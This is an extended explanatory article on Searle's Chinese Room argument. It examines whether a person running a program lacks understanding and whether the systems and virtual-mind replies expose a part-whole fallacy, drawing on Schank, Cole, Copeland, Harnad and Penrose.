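# The Chinese Room argument: does it show that a person running a program has no intentionality, or does it commit a fallacy of extrapolation?

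## The room, the program and the question

The Chinese Room is an argument in the philosophy of mind against the view that a computer could understand language just by running the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) introduced it in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room, answering questions written in Chinese by following instructions written in English. The answers are so good that people outside believe a Chinese speaker wrote them, yet the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle reasoned that a computer running the same instructions has nothing the person lacks, so it would not understand Chinese either, and that the same would be true of any other program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the paper appeared with 27 commentaries,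 and probably no philosophical argument in cognitive science has drawn more discussion since Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence.

### The scenario of 1980

To test a theory of mind, Searle asked what it would be like if his own mind worked the way all minds work according to the theory. So he imagined himself as the person in the room.

The person has a large batch of Chinese writing and is not even confident of telling it apart from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. The person then receives a second batch, with rules in English for correlating it with the first. The person understands these rules as well as any English speaker would, and applies them by looking only at the shapes of the symbols. A third batch comes with more English rules, for matching its symbols with those of the first two batches and for choosing which shapes to hand back in response to which shapes.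 Unknown to the person, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story", the third "questions", the symbols handed back "answers", and the English rules "the program".

Searle illustrated the kind of story he had in mind with two examples in English. In the first, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the second, the hamburger pleases him and he leaves a large tip. Neither story states whether the man ate the hamburger, but a human reader infers that he did not in the first and did in the second. Given the stories and questions in Chinese, the person in the room also produces the right answers, but has no idea that the slips of paper concern a restaurant, a hamburger or a man.

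Searle then supposed that the person becomes so quick with the rules, and the programmers so skilled at writing them, that nobody could tell the Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He also supposed that the people outside send in stories and questions in English, which the person answers by understanding them. The English questions serve as a control. The same person gives equally good answers in both languages but understands only one of them, so understanding cannot consist in giving good answers. This challenges Turing's test, his 1950 proposal that a computer should count as intelligent if it can pass for a human in written conversation.

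### Schank's programs and their scripts

Searle based the three batches on software that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had built to answer questions about short stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program as SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism.

A script, in this sense, is a stored outline of a routine situation. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson introduced the idea in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) to account for what people know about such situations. The restaurant script lists the standard roles (customer, waiter, cook), the standard objects (menu, food, bill) and the usual order of events. Schank and Abelson also meant scripts as a theory of human memory. According to Bower et al. (1979), each person learns hundreds of such stereotypes, such as those for visiting a dentist or riding a bus, through experience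 or secondhand.

SAM turned each sentence of a story into a formal record of who did what, and matched the record against patterns in a script. When the story skipped a step, SAM filled it in from the script's default path. Given that John went to a restaurant and ordered lasagna, it could add that he had looked around, seen an empty table, walked over to it and sat down. The script also held the usual obligations (the customer orders, the staff serve, the customer pays) and some ways the routine can break down, such as a customer losing his temper and leaving. SAM drew its answers from the resulting chain of causally linked events, so it could answer questions about things the story left unsaid.

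Course slides from the University of Pittsburgh reproduce one of SAM's runs on a story very close to Searle's. John asks for a hot dog, learns that there are none, orders a hamburger, receives a burnt one and leaves. When asked whether John had sat down, SAM printed "Probably." It answered that he did not eat the hamburger because it was overdone, and that he did not pay because he was angry and had left, although the story mentions neither anger nor a bill.

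In the mid-1970s, SAM was a small program with regular scripts for three situations (a bus ride, a subway ride and a restaurant meal). The largest, the restaurant script, ran to about 64,000 characters, or some thirty pages of print. SAM could paraphrase a story in Chinese as well as in English, but nobody would have mistaken it for a native speaker of either. Searle's scenario begins with this real program, which a patient person might conceivably work through by hand, and moves on to an imaginary one whose answers no Chinese speaker could fault and whose size nobody knew. Searle thought the difference did not matter. He wrote that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs and applied equally to other well-known programs of the time and to any computer simulation of human mental phenomena.

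### A computer made of a person and paper

The idea that a person can run a program is older than Searle's paper. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a set of simple steps, written in a natural language, for a person to carry out with pencil and paper. His example played chess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols going in and out are chess moves. During the Second World War, Turing had already written instructions for clerks, then known as "computers", who helped to decipher German messages without needing to know what their calculations were for.

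The Chinese Room is a paper machine with stories in place of chess. This matters to the argument because it makes the person part of an implementation, a physical process that carries out a program, as distinct from the program's text in a ledger. Searle could then reason as follows. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese. The person runs it but does not understand Chinese, so running the program is not enough.

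Suppose the operator of Turing's chess machine wins a game without knowing that chess exists. One could say that nobody in the room plays chess, that the operator plays it unknowingly, or that the player is the operator together with the manual and the paper. The last answer seems fairly natural for chess, and someone might resist the Chinese Room argument by saying the same about understanding a story. One point in dispute is whether the answer is any less natural there.

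### Strong AI, and the words of the argument

Searle did not object to "weak AI", his name for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. A psychologist might use SAM in this way, to test whether scripts would yield the answers that people give. "Strong AI" is his name for the view that running the right program is enough by itself for understanding and other mental states. On that view, SAM literally understands the story when it prints that John did not eat the hamburger.

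Searle also attributed to strong AI the claim that the program explains how human beings understand stories. His case against this claim was weaker. He admitted that he had not proved that symbol manipulation plays no part in human understanding, and argued only that nobody had given a reason to believe it did.

It is unclear whether Schank believed in strong AI. He and Abelson described SAM as "capable of using scripts to understand", but people also say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and Searle thought such figures of speech not worth disputing. In a note to his paper, Searle says he is not suggesting that Schank held the view. He instead cited the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon for a plain statement of it, because they had claimed in 1963 that computers have exactly the kind of cognition that humans have.

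Syntax, in this debate, means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them by shape alone. A rule to write "squoggle squoggle" after "squiggle squiggle" is purely syntactic. Semantics is what symbols mean, refer to and are true of. The word "hamburger", for example, refers to hamburgers. Searle illustrated the difference with arithmetic. A computer that receives "2 plus 2 equals?" will print "4", but in his view this "4" does not stand for the number four, or for anything else, to the computer. Storing a definition of "4" in the machine would not help, because the definition would consist of more symbols.

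Searle did not define understanding but relied on clear cases. He understood stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese, while his adding machine understood nothing. Critics had told him that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, with borderline cases that call for a decision. He agreed, but replied that his argument depends only on the clear cases at either end. That seems fair for the person in the room, who plainly understands no Chinese. It is less clear that this reply helps with an unfamiliar kind of system, where people may disagree about which cases are clear.

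Intentionality is a technical term for the property of being about something, and it has little to do with intending in the everyday sense. A belief can be about Paris and a desire can be directed at chocolate, but a vague anxiety with no object has no intentionality. The object need not exist, since people can think about Harry Potter.

Philosophers distinguish original intentionality, which a state has in its own right, from derived intentionality, which it has only because someone interprets it. The slips that leave the room are about a hamburger because Chinese readers interpret them that way, whereas a reader's belief that the man left his hamburger uneaten is about a hamburger whether or not anyone interprets it. Some of the first commentators objected that the symbols in the room are meaningful Chinese. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle answered that their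 meaning is relative to observers, and that his argument concerned original intentionality, which he called "intrinsic". Searle also applied the distinction to speech. In his later theory, as Klawitter explains it in *Intentionality of perception*, a speech act can represent a state of affairs only because it draws on intentionality that is not itself derived.

The person in the room has beliefs about the rules, intends to follow them, and can see the shapes on the paper, so it is inaccurate to say that they have no intentionality. They lack states about the restaurant and the hamburger that they could have got from the Chinese text, and Searle accordingly wrote of the "relevant" intentionality. In 2010 Searle described the argument as showing that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the original argument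 does not directly support this wider conclusion, and that someone might hold that a program could produce understanding without producing consciousness.

### Two propositions and what follows from them

Searle presented the paper as exploring two propositions. The first is that causal features of the brain produce intentionality in human beings and animals. He considered this an empirical fact and meant that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. The second is that running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality. Searle uses the room to establish the second proposition, which most of the paper defends.

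He drew three consequences:

- The brain cannot produce intentionality merely by running a program. Searle called this a strict logical consequence of the two propositions. It leaves room for a program to be part of the explanation, so long as it is not the whole.
- Anything that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He meant this as a trivial consequence of the first proposition.
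- Nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing programs. A builder would have to duplicate the causal powers of the brain.

The middle claim is trivial only if "equal causal powers" means no more than "enough power to produce intentionality". On this weaker reading, the claim is true but tells an engineer very little. A stronger reading would require other things to resemble brains to have intentionality. This does not follow from the fact that brains suffice for it, just as a match's ability to light a fire does not show that every lighter must resemble a match. Searle seems to have intended the weaker reading, because he allowed that Martians with brains made of quite different stuff might have minds, and regarded this as an empirical question.

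Searle denied only that a thing could think *solely* because it runs the right program. He accepted that machines can think, since human beings are machines in his sense of the word. He also accepted that an artificial machine with neurons sufficiently like ours could think, and that perhaps one with a different chemistry could. He even granted that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything one can correctly describe as running some program, since human beings fit that description too.

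### Three questions to keep apart

The question is whether the person understands Chinese. Searle found it obvious that the person does not, and even defenders of the systems reply, the first objection he considered, agree.

According to the systems reply, even if the person does not understand Chinese, the whole system may, meaning the person together with the program, the stored symbols and the working notes. Searle wrote that in the Chinese case "the computer is me", but an ordinary computer contains its program and memory, while the person in the room has them on paper. It therefore takes a further argument to show that if the person does not understand Chinese, neither does everything that corresponds to the computer.

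Searle thought the answer for one program holds for all programs, because a human being could follow any formal rules without understanding what they were about. He later backed this with a three-axiom argument that mentions no particular program and rests on the premise that syntax is never enough for semantics. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who used the Chinese Room against the view that computation produces mental qualities, conceded in 1990 that it is less persuasive for very complex programs than for simple ones. His concession bears on the word "never" in Searle's second proposition. A single program that produced understanding anywhere in the room, merely by running, would refute that proposition. The failure of SAM, with its thirty pages on restaurants, shows only that one small program was not enough.

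## Does the person's ignorance show that nothing there understands?

Searle imagined one person and drew a conclusion about every computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his reasoning in three steps, in which C is a program for conversing fluently in Chinese and a "computing system" is anything, human or otherwise, that can run a program:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program C such that any computing system that runs C thereby comes to understand Chinese.
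2. I could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The word "thereby" excludes irrelevant cases. A person who ran C by day and took Chinese lessons in the evening would come to understand Chinese, but not by running C. The word "could" matters because nobody has run such a program by hand, and Searle's argument needs only a possible case. If running C is enough for understanding, then nothing can run C and fail to understand, so one possible failure refutes the claim.

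The argument is valid in form, so anyone who disputes the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that a word changes meaning between premises.

### Which thing does the understanding?

The word "system" needs care, because Schank was not consistent about what understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he credited the computer with understanding in the title of a 1978 paper, but credited the program, SAM, in the text. The two differ, since many computers can run the same program. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that if programming could produce thought, some being would have to do the thinking, whether the computer, a part of it, the program or something else. Olson found that hardly anyone had discussed which it would be, and that a satisfying answer was hard to find.

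The meaning of "system" affects the argument. If it means whatever carries out the instructions, then the person in the room is the system, and the person's failure to understand contradicts strong AI, as Searle wanted. But few defenders of strong AI would accept step 1 on this reading, because the part of a computer that carries out instructions is its central processing unit (CPU), and they do not claim that this chip understands stories. If "system" instead means the CPU together with the program and the memory, they would accept step 1, but the person is then only a part of the system, so step 2 no longer contradicts step 1.

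The philosopher John Haugeland made roughly this complaint in a 2002 collection of essays on the argument. He wrote that Searle had asked what it would be like to be the CPU of a mind, and that neither the question nor the answer was very interesting. He accused Searle of two fallacies, reasoning from a part to the whole and using a term in two senses.

### Doubts about the person

Step 2 combines two claims, that the person does not understand Chinese and that the person runs the program. Critics have questioned both.

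Searle's evidence that he would not understand Chinese is that he would seem to himself not to understand it. According to Rapaport, the philosopher Larry Hauser objected that one can understand something without feeling that one does, and that Searle relied on the "dubious" principle that a person's own denial of understanding carries special authority. The philosopher Ned Block had described a person running the program as aware only of working out which noises to make next, given the noises just heard and some mental notes. Rapaport observed that beginners in a foreign language are in much the same position. A beginner may feel that they do not understand, while a native speaker talking with them judges that they do, and Rapaport thought the native speaker's judgment should prevail.

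Hauser is right about the logic. People who insist they have forgotten their school French sometimes find that they can follow a French road sign. But the beginner and the lapsed student can show what they know outside the conversation, for instance by translating a word or fetching the thing it names. The person in the room can do neither. They cannot say in English what the last story was about, and if shown a hamburger, they cannot find the characters for it on a page of Chinese. The case that the person does not understand therefore rests on missing abilities as well as a missing feeling, and most critics of the argument have accepted it.

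Searle had a more ambitious answer available. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his maxim that one should "always insist on the first-person point of view", and his later view that the mind consists entirely of conscious experiences. If that is correct, nothing counts as understanding unless someone consciously experiences it. Daniel Dennett and others objected that this was a kind of dualism, the doctrine that mind and matter are separate. Searle denied it, because he held that brain processes cause consciousness and that consciousness exists in the brain. Whether or not the theory is dualist, defenders of strong AI do not have to accept it, so an argument that depended on it would persuade few people who did not already agree with Searle.

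The computer scientist Patrick Hayes raised the other doubt in an electronic debate that Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*. He claimed that the person in the room only simulates running the program, like a programmer who works through code with pencil and paper to find a mistake. An instruction that enters a computer's processor physically causes the machine to change state, whereas the person reads the instruction, understands it and decides whether to comply.

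Hayes proposed a test for the version in which the person has memorised the rules. A tester asks the person a question in Chinese and, while waiting for the answer, asks in English how it is going. If the person replies that they are trying to keep track of all the rules, then in Hayes's view no program is running. If it were, it would have taken over the person's speech and attention, and the reply would come from a Chinese speaker puzzled by the English.

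Nobody else in the debate accepted this. Block replied that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that obeys them, and that an outburst in English would show that the implementation was defective, not that there was none. The computer scientist Donald Perlis noted that a user can interrupt a program on an ordinary computer and resume it later, and nobody concludes that it was never running. The psychologist Stevan Harnad asked whether it matters if a machine or a finger moves a bead on an abacus, so long as the bead goes to the right place for the right reason. He thought that a definition of running a program should not mention minds. Hayes answered that his condition was instead a complete physical account of how the thing works, which nobody can yet give for a person who follows rules.

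Hayes's distinction would protect strong AI from Searle's argument, but it would weaken part of strong AI's appeal, which is that anything that goes through the right steps will do, whatever it is made of. Anyone who holds that a person with a rule book goes through the right steps but does not run the program has to explain which further physical facts matter, and Hayes admitted that his notion of implementation was not yet exact. His position also differs from the systems reply. On his view, it may be that nothing in the room understands Chinese, because nothing there runs the program, but an electronic computer that did run it might understand.

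### From the person to the whole system

The systems reply grants that the person running the program does not understand Chinese, but credits the whole system with understanding. The philosopher Georges Rey said that the person is just the CPU, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that the human being is only an implementer and has no significance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Margaret Boden suggested that the scenario misleads readers because the person, unlike a CPU, is a conscious agent, so they naturally take the person's point of view and overlook the system as a whole. She also pointed out that psychologists credit people, not their brains, with understanding English, although people could not understand it without their brains.

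If Searle argued that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese because the person doesn't, he made a part-to-whole inference, concluding that a whole lacks a property because one of its parts lacks it. Such inferences are sometimes safe. For example, if no brick in a wall is made of gold, the wall isn't either. But no brick in a house has a kitchen, and no single neuron understands English, yet houses have kitchens and people understand English. The form of the inference doesn't guarantee a true conclusion, so Searle needed a reason to think that understanding is like being made of gold in this respect. His inference is also weaker than the one about bricks, because it starts from one part of the system rather than all of them.

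Searle's immediate reaction was that the reply is too implausible to need an answer. He wrote that if a person does not understand Chinese, it is hard to see how the conjunction of that person and some bits of paper could. He thought only someone in the grip of an ideology would believe it. He was describing how the idea struck him, and it probably strikes many readers the same way. But "bits of paper" does not convey what would have to be written on them, and people who find strong AI credible do not share the reaction. Searle also gave an argument, presumably because he saw that he needed something better.

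### Memorising the program

Searle asked us to imagine that the person memorizes the rules and the data banks and does every calculation in their head. The person can then leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside the person, who still does not know that the story is about a restaurant or that a certain word means "hamburger". Searle concluded that the system does not understand Chinese either, because it contains nothing that the person does not.

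This is a reasonable argument. If a defender of strong AI thinks the notes and ledger gave the whole system its understanding, it is hard to see why the same information should stop working once someone has memorised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a later argument by Andy Clark and David Chalmers about a man called Otto, who has lost his memory and relies on a notebook. If a notebook can extend what Otto can recall, then a person who memorises a notebook should gain whatever abilities the person and the notebook had together. On this reasoning, if there is no understanding of Chinese after the memorising, there was none before it.

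The difficulty is to show that there is none after it. Searle's conclusion would follow at once if the person and the system had become the same thing, since one thing cannot both understand Chinese and fail to understand it. But they have not. The person speaks English, remembers a childhood and gets bored, and none of this is part of running C. David Cole and Block each argued that the result would be less like a person who had turned into the system than like a case of multiple personality, with two subjects in one head. Searle did not quite claim that the two were identical either. He wrote that "the system is just a part of him", and his argument then runs as follows:

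1. The person does not understand Chinese.
2. The system is a part of the person.
3. If a person does not understand Chinese, no part of that person understands Chinese.
4. So the system does not understand Chinese.

Searle did not state line 3, but his conclusion does not follow without it. The philosopher Jack Copeland made this diagnosis in a 2002 paper. He argued that no one is entitled to assume line 3, and offered a counterexample. In his account, when someone catches a cricket ball, modules in the brain get the hand to the right place at the right moment by solving tensor equations that most cricketers could not solve themselves. So a part of a person can solve a problem that the person cannot. In the same way, Copeland argued, something inside Searle's head might understand Chinese although Searle does not.

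The memorising answer reverses the inference. In the room, Searle had to reason from a part (the person) to the whole that contained it. Once the person has memorised everything, Searle has to reason from a whole (the person again) to a part. Neither inference is safe in general, because a whole and its parts can have different properties, as when a bus that is not round has round wheels.

The cricket ball example is open to two objections, and both seem fair. The first is that the module does not literally solve equations. It produces the movements that a solution would specify, and the mathematics belongs to the scientists who describe it. Searle would very likely have said this, since he said the same about his adding machine. The second is that solving an equation is not understanding anything, so the example refutes a broad principle about abilities but not a narrower one about understanding.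 Searle would still have to defend the narrower principle. He could argue that understanding has to be conscious and that a person is aware of all the conscious states in their own head, but Cole and Block deny the second claim when they compare the case to multiple personality. Copeland needed to show only that Searle had not ruled out an understander inside the person, and he seems to have done that.

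In his original paper, Searle considered a version of this objection, in which the person now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that the Chinese subsystem is really a part of the English one, a part that shuffles meaningless symbols according to rules written in English.

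Hauser's objection is strongest here. Searle attributes to the Chinese subsystem what is really the person's knowledge of what the rules require. The person can report that much, and Searle took the report to cover everything there was to know. On the view he was attacking, the subsystem would know about hamburgers and nothing about squiggles, much as an English speaker knows about hamburgers and nothing about the electrical signals in their own brain. The person's testimony is good evidence about the person, but it is unclear why it should be evidence about a subsystem whose contents, if it has any, the person could not inspect.

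### Jekyll, Hyde and the virtual mind

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) called the person who has memorised the rules Mr. Hyde, and the process that Hyde carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone will agree that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Jekyll does, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met". He noted that Jekyll and Hyde take turns with one body in Stevenson's novel, whereas in Searle's scenario both are active at once, because Hyde is interpreting a program that specifies Jekyll.

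An interpreter, in the technical sense used here, is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions one at a time. McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, remarked that computers do this constantly, and that a person who had memorised the rules would be doing the same. He now called the two personalities Man1, who executes the rules, and Man2, the personality of the resulting process. On his account, only Man2 knows Chinese. He joked that if people ordinarily ran several such processes, nobody could say simply that Searle had written his article, because it might have been Searle3, over the objections of Searle1 and Searle2.

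On the virtual mind reply, the person, the ledger and the paper bring about a subject that understands Chinese and is none of these things, nor all of them together, whereas on the systems reply the three together understand Chinese. In computing, a virtual thing, such as a character in a video game, exists because a program is running and not as a separate piece of hardware. A game may contain a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and neither description fits the console. Strong AI then becomes the claim that a running computer creates understanding, without specifying whose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marvin Minsky suggested a reply of this kind when Searle's article first appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher.

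The philosopher Tim Maudlin took up the idea in 1989, in a paper about Olympia, an imaginary computer that works by moving water between buckets. He concluded that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning two minds that exist together and share no mental states. The same paper argues that computation cannot account for consciousness, so Maudlin was not rejecting Searle's argument to protect strong AI.

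Chalmers defended a similar position in 1996. He called the person a "demon" who merely makes the causes and effects follow one another in the right order. He argued that the room may contain two mental systems in the same physical space, one arising from the organisation of the person's brain and the other from the organisation of the symbols the person manipulates. The demon's experiences belong to the first system and are not evidence about the second. Perlis, in the debate of Hayes and colleagues, compared the arrangement to layers of software in a computer, where each layer carries out the operations of the one above. On this view, Searle's brain produces Searle's mind, which produces another mind by following the rules. Penrose and Harnad rejected virtual minds altogether.

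### Cole's program that answers in two languages

None of this gives a reason to think that the understander, if there is one, would be someone other than the person, but Cole gave one. He began by noting how little Searle said about the conversation. SAM could answer a few questions about customers in restaurants, all in the third person. A program that passed for a native speaker would also have to deal with questions such as how tall it is, where it lives, what it had for breakfast and what it thinks of Mao. The answers in Chinese would not be the person's own. They might describe someone tall who lived in Beijing and had eaten porridge, even if the person was short, lived in Berkeley and had skipped breakfast. Apart from the person's willingness to work, nothing about their character or memory would affect the answers.

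In 1991 Cole added a case with two languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the outline, and it helps to take it slowly:

1. One person runs one program. It produces answers to questions in Chinese and also to questions in Korean.
2. The Chinese answers express one set of memories, beliefs and desires, and the Korean answers a quite different set. Asked in Chinese whether they know Korean, the respondent says no. Asked in Korean about Chinese, the respondent also says no.
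3. If there is understanding behind these answers, the behaviour suggests that there are two minds, one that understands only Chinese and one that understands only Korean.
4. A single mind cannot both understand Korean and not understand it. So the two minds are not identical with each other.
5. Two different things cannot both be identical with a third. So the two minds cannot both be the person, and there is no reason to pick one of them over the other. Nor can they both be the physical system.
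6. So if running the program creates understanding, the one who understands is neither the person nor the physical system.

This does not depend on the choice of Korean. Searle's scenario also includes questions in English. If the room were asked about breakfast in both languages, it would give two incompatible accounts, only one of them true of the person.

Cole concludes only that if there is understanding of Chinese, it is not the person's. That is enough to damage the narrow argument, because the person will report understanding nothing whether or not the program creates a mind that understands Chinese. Searle's evidence therefore cannot settle whether such a mind exists.

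The case does not show that a second mind exists. In step 3, Cole treats fluent answers as evidence of understanding, which is the very point Searle disputed. A novelist can write letters from two characters who have different memories and do not know each other's language, and nobody infers that the novelist has created two people. Defenders of the reply often use a comparison with video games, where the clever character and the stupid one are distinct, but few players believe that either of them understands anything.

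Another doubt about step 3 is that the respondents' denials might be false. A single mind that knew both languages could play two people who each knew one, as an actor might. The system would then contain only one understander, so the conflict that Cole relied on in step 4 would disappear and the systems reply could again be correct. But that mind would not be the person's, since the person does not know what either set of answers means. Cole's point against Searle still holds, though his further claim that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that produce them looks less secure.

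A virtual mind would also be a strange sort of thing. Rapaport considered someone asking the room, in Chinese, whether it is in pain. An English speaker asked this in English understands the question, considers how they feel and answers. It is much less clear who or what would do this in the room, or to whom the word "you" refers. If it refers to the person together with the instruction book, Rapaport asked, where would the pain be, and how would anything feel it? These questions do not refute the virtual mind reply, but its defenders need to answer them. Olson's complaint that nobody had properly said what the thinking being would be applies to those defenders too.

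### Who assumes what is in dispute?

Searle complained that the systems reply begs the question, assuming what it is supposed to prove. The only ground for saying that some subsystem understands Chinese, he wrote, is that it passes Turing's test, and whether passing the test is enough for understanding is one of the points at issue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shaffer's *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009) also argues that the familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question. The encyclopedia adds that Jahren's *Can semantics be syntactic?* (1990) makes the same charge against a different objection to Searle, from Rapaport, which Jahren thought would convince only someone who already assumed strong AI.

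The charge is fair against anyone who asserts, without giving a further reason, that the system understands Chinese. Kurzweil came close to this when he wrote that a system that appears able to understand Chinese would have to understand it. But a critic can also use the systems reply just to show that Searle's argument has a gap. In the debate of Hayes and colleagues, Perlis said that he was only pointing out a gap in a disproof of strong AI, not proving that strong AI is true. Searle set out to show that no program is ever enough, so he has to exclude the other candidates for understanding. A critic who names one he has not excluded does not have to prove that it exists.

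Perlis then turned the charge back on Searle. Strong AI, as he understood it, is the view that a mind arises at a higher level from mindless operations at a lower one. Searle had put himself at the lower level, where the theory predicts that he will not notice that mind. When he concluded that nothing in the room understood, he was therefore denying strong AI, not refuting it. Perlis thought that the person was a distraction, and that Searle might as well have pointed at a computer and declared that it did not understand.

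The most careful defence came from Harnad, who recalls in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* that he edited the journal that published Searle's paper. He conceded that the argument is not a proof. In the debate with Perlis, he said that neither Searle nor anyone or anything else in him would understand Chinese when Searle ran the program, but he described both answers as judgments of plausibility. He allowed that it is logically possible for Searle to come to understand Chinese by memorising the rules, for a second mind to appear in him, or for him to understand unconsciously. But nobody can prove that a stone does not understand Chinese either, and people are right to believe that it does not.

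Harnad thought Searle had found a way around the problem that nobody can ordinarily check from the inside whether another thing has a mind. Because of this problem, if a computer conversed perfectly, no one could contradict the claim that it understood. But defenders of strong AI hold that it makes no difference what runs the program, so a person can take the computer's place and report back. Harnad called this a "periscope" across the barrier between minds. The person reports finding only rules and squiggles. Harnad thought that anyone who still insisted that a hidden mind understands was using science fiction to save a theory. He considered childhood abuse a more likely cause of a split personality than memorizing a set of rules. He suggested that people see a mind in such a system because they can read its output, and then forget that the interpretation is their own.

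Perlis and Harnad came closest to their real disagreement when they discussed chess. Perlis gave an example much like Turing's chess machine, but with rules about pixels and motor commands. He claimed nobody would deny that chess is being played, though not by the person who follows the rules. Harnad did deny it, arguing that chess needs a player and that there is none here, only symbols that an observer can interpret as chess.

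Harnad's version is easier to defend than a claim of proof, but it carries less weight. Most people accept that the person would not understand Chinese. But the periscope shows only what running the program is like for the person who runs it, not whether anything else in the person understands Chinese. To conclude that nothing else does, one must already think it unlikely that running a program could produce a mind. Many people do think so, and they may be right, but someone who began by thinking it likely would learn little from the person's report. Perlis also overstated his case when he claimed that the room adds nothing. It shows vividly that perfect answers can come from a process in which the one doing the work understands none of them. Before Searle's paper, it was easier to assume that fluent answers settled whether there was understanding.

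Searle had another objection, which does not depend on how things seem to the person. If an input, an output and a program in between are enough for understanding, then the systems reply attributes understanding to far too many things. At some level of description a stomach processes information, and one could treat food as its input. Searle saw no principled way to count the Chinese subsystem as a mind and exclude the stomach, the heart and the liver. A defender of strong AI can answer that only the *right* program produces understanding, and that nobody has suggested that a stomach runs it. McCarthy also proposed that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about the system. This is sometimes true even of a thermostat, as when a parent tells a child that a candle held underneath will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. Ascribing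 beliefs to a stomach has no obvious use. Searle would not have been satisfied, because he wanted a distinction that lies in the systems themselves and not in what observers find useful. McCarthy was content to do without one. In his 1989 letter he wrote that it was optional whether to say that a system "really has" its beliefs, since we have no better basis for ascribing beliefs to one another.

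Shaffer proposed to repair the systems reply by turning it into a claim about possibility. He argued that in some possible worlds understanding emerges from sufficiently complex manipulation of symbols, and that this is enough to block Searle's conclusion. It does block the claim that programs and understanding can never go together, but Searle's target was the view that the program is *sufficient* for understanding. If understanding emerges from a program in some possible worlds and not in others, then something besides the program makes the difference, such as the laws of nature, and Searle could accept that. A defence of strong AI along these lines would have to show that understanding emerges wherever the program runs, or at least wherever it runs in a world with laws like ours.

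### An experiment on the virtual mind

In 2005 Christian Kaernbach reported an attempt to test the virtual mind reply on real people. He used a finite field, a number system with a limited number of elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. With five elements, one counts from 0 to 4 and then starts again at 0, so 3 plus 4 makes 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters in the problems, the rules and the answers, and did not tell the participants what the letters stood for. At first they looked up the answers in a table. Later they worked from memory, like Searle's person after leaving the room.

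The participants mastered the rules but did not report any knowledge of what the symbols meant. To test whether they knew it unconsciously, Kaernbach compared the pattern of their reaction times with that of a control group who knew the letters stood for numbers. If something in the uninformed participants was treating the letters as numbers, they might be quick and slow on the same problems as the informed group. The two patterns correlated quite highly, but Kaernbach traced the similarity to memory load and to response priming, in which what came just before a response speeds it up. Both effects depend on the symbols and rules, not on what the symbols mean. He found no evidence that the uninformed participants had unconscious knowledge of the arithmetic.

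The experiment gives modest support to Searle's claim about the person. People can learn to handle symbols correctly, even from memory, without finding out what the symbols are about. It is a much weaker test of the virtual mind reply, because Searle and his critics would both have predicted Kaernbach's result. The "program" was a table small enough to memorise, and defenders of the reply have no reason to expect that running it would create a mind of any kind. McCarthy, for one, had required other conditions for understanding. Kaernbach was also looking for knowledge that would show up in the participants' own reaction times. In the cases that Cole and Maudlin described, the person has no access to the second mind's knowledge, and the speed of its answers depends on how fast the person can work through the rules.

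## How Penrose used the argument, and his reservation about complexity

The table that Kaernbach's participants learned was tiny. Penrose questioned whether the Chinese Room argument works as well for an enormous program as for a small one, although he agreed with Searle that strong AI is false. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he argued that conscious thought is not computation. He then summarised the book chapter by chapter in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (Penrose, 1990), the journal that had published Searle's paper ten years earlier. The summary appeared with commentaries from other researchers.

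### What Penrose accepted and what he doubted

Penrose told the story much as Searle had. He began with Schank and Abelson's programs, whose right answers about restaurants seem to suggest "some primitive understanding". He tended to say "algorithm", meaning a step-by-step mechanical procedure, where Searle would say "program".

Penrose found Searle's argument "quite persuasive" for programs of fairly limited complication, such as Schank's. But he called it "by no means conclusive", especially for the immensely more complicated programs that, according to strong AI, might be necessary for actual consciousness. He suggested that consciousness may require some "critical" amount of complication. He added that an algorithm's awareness, if it has any, need not logically affect the awareness of the person carrying it out, however simple or complicated the algorithm is.

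Penrose was careful to raise the critical amount of complexity as a question, and he gave no estimate of it. He made it a condition for consciousness, whereas people had credited Schank's programs with understanding stories. The word "especially" implies that he did not think the argument conclusive even for small programs.

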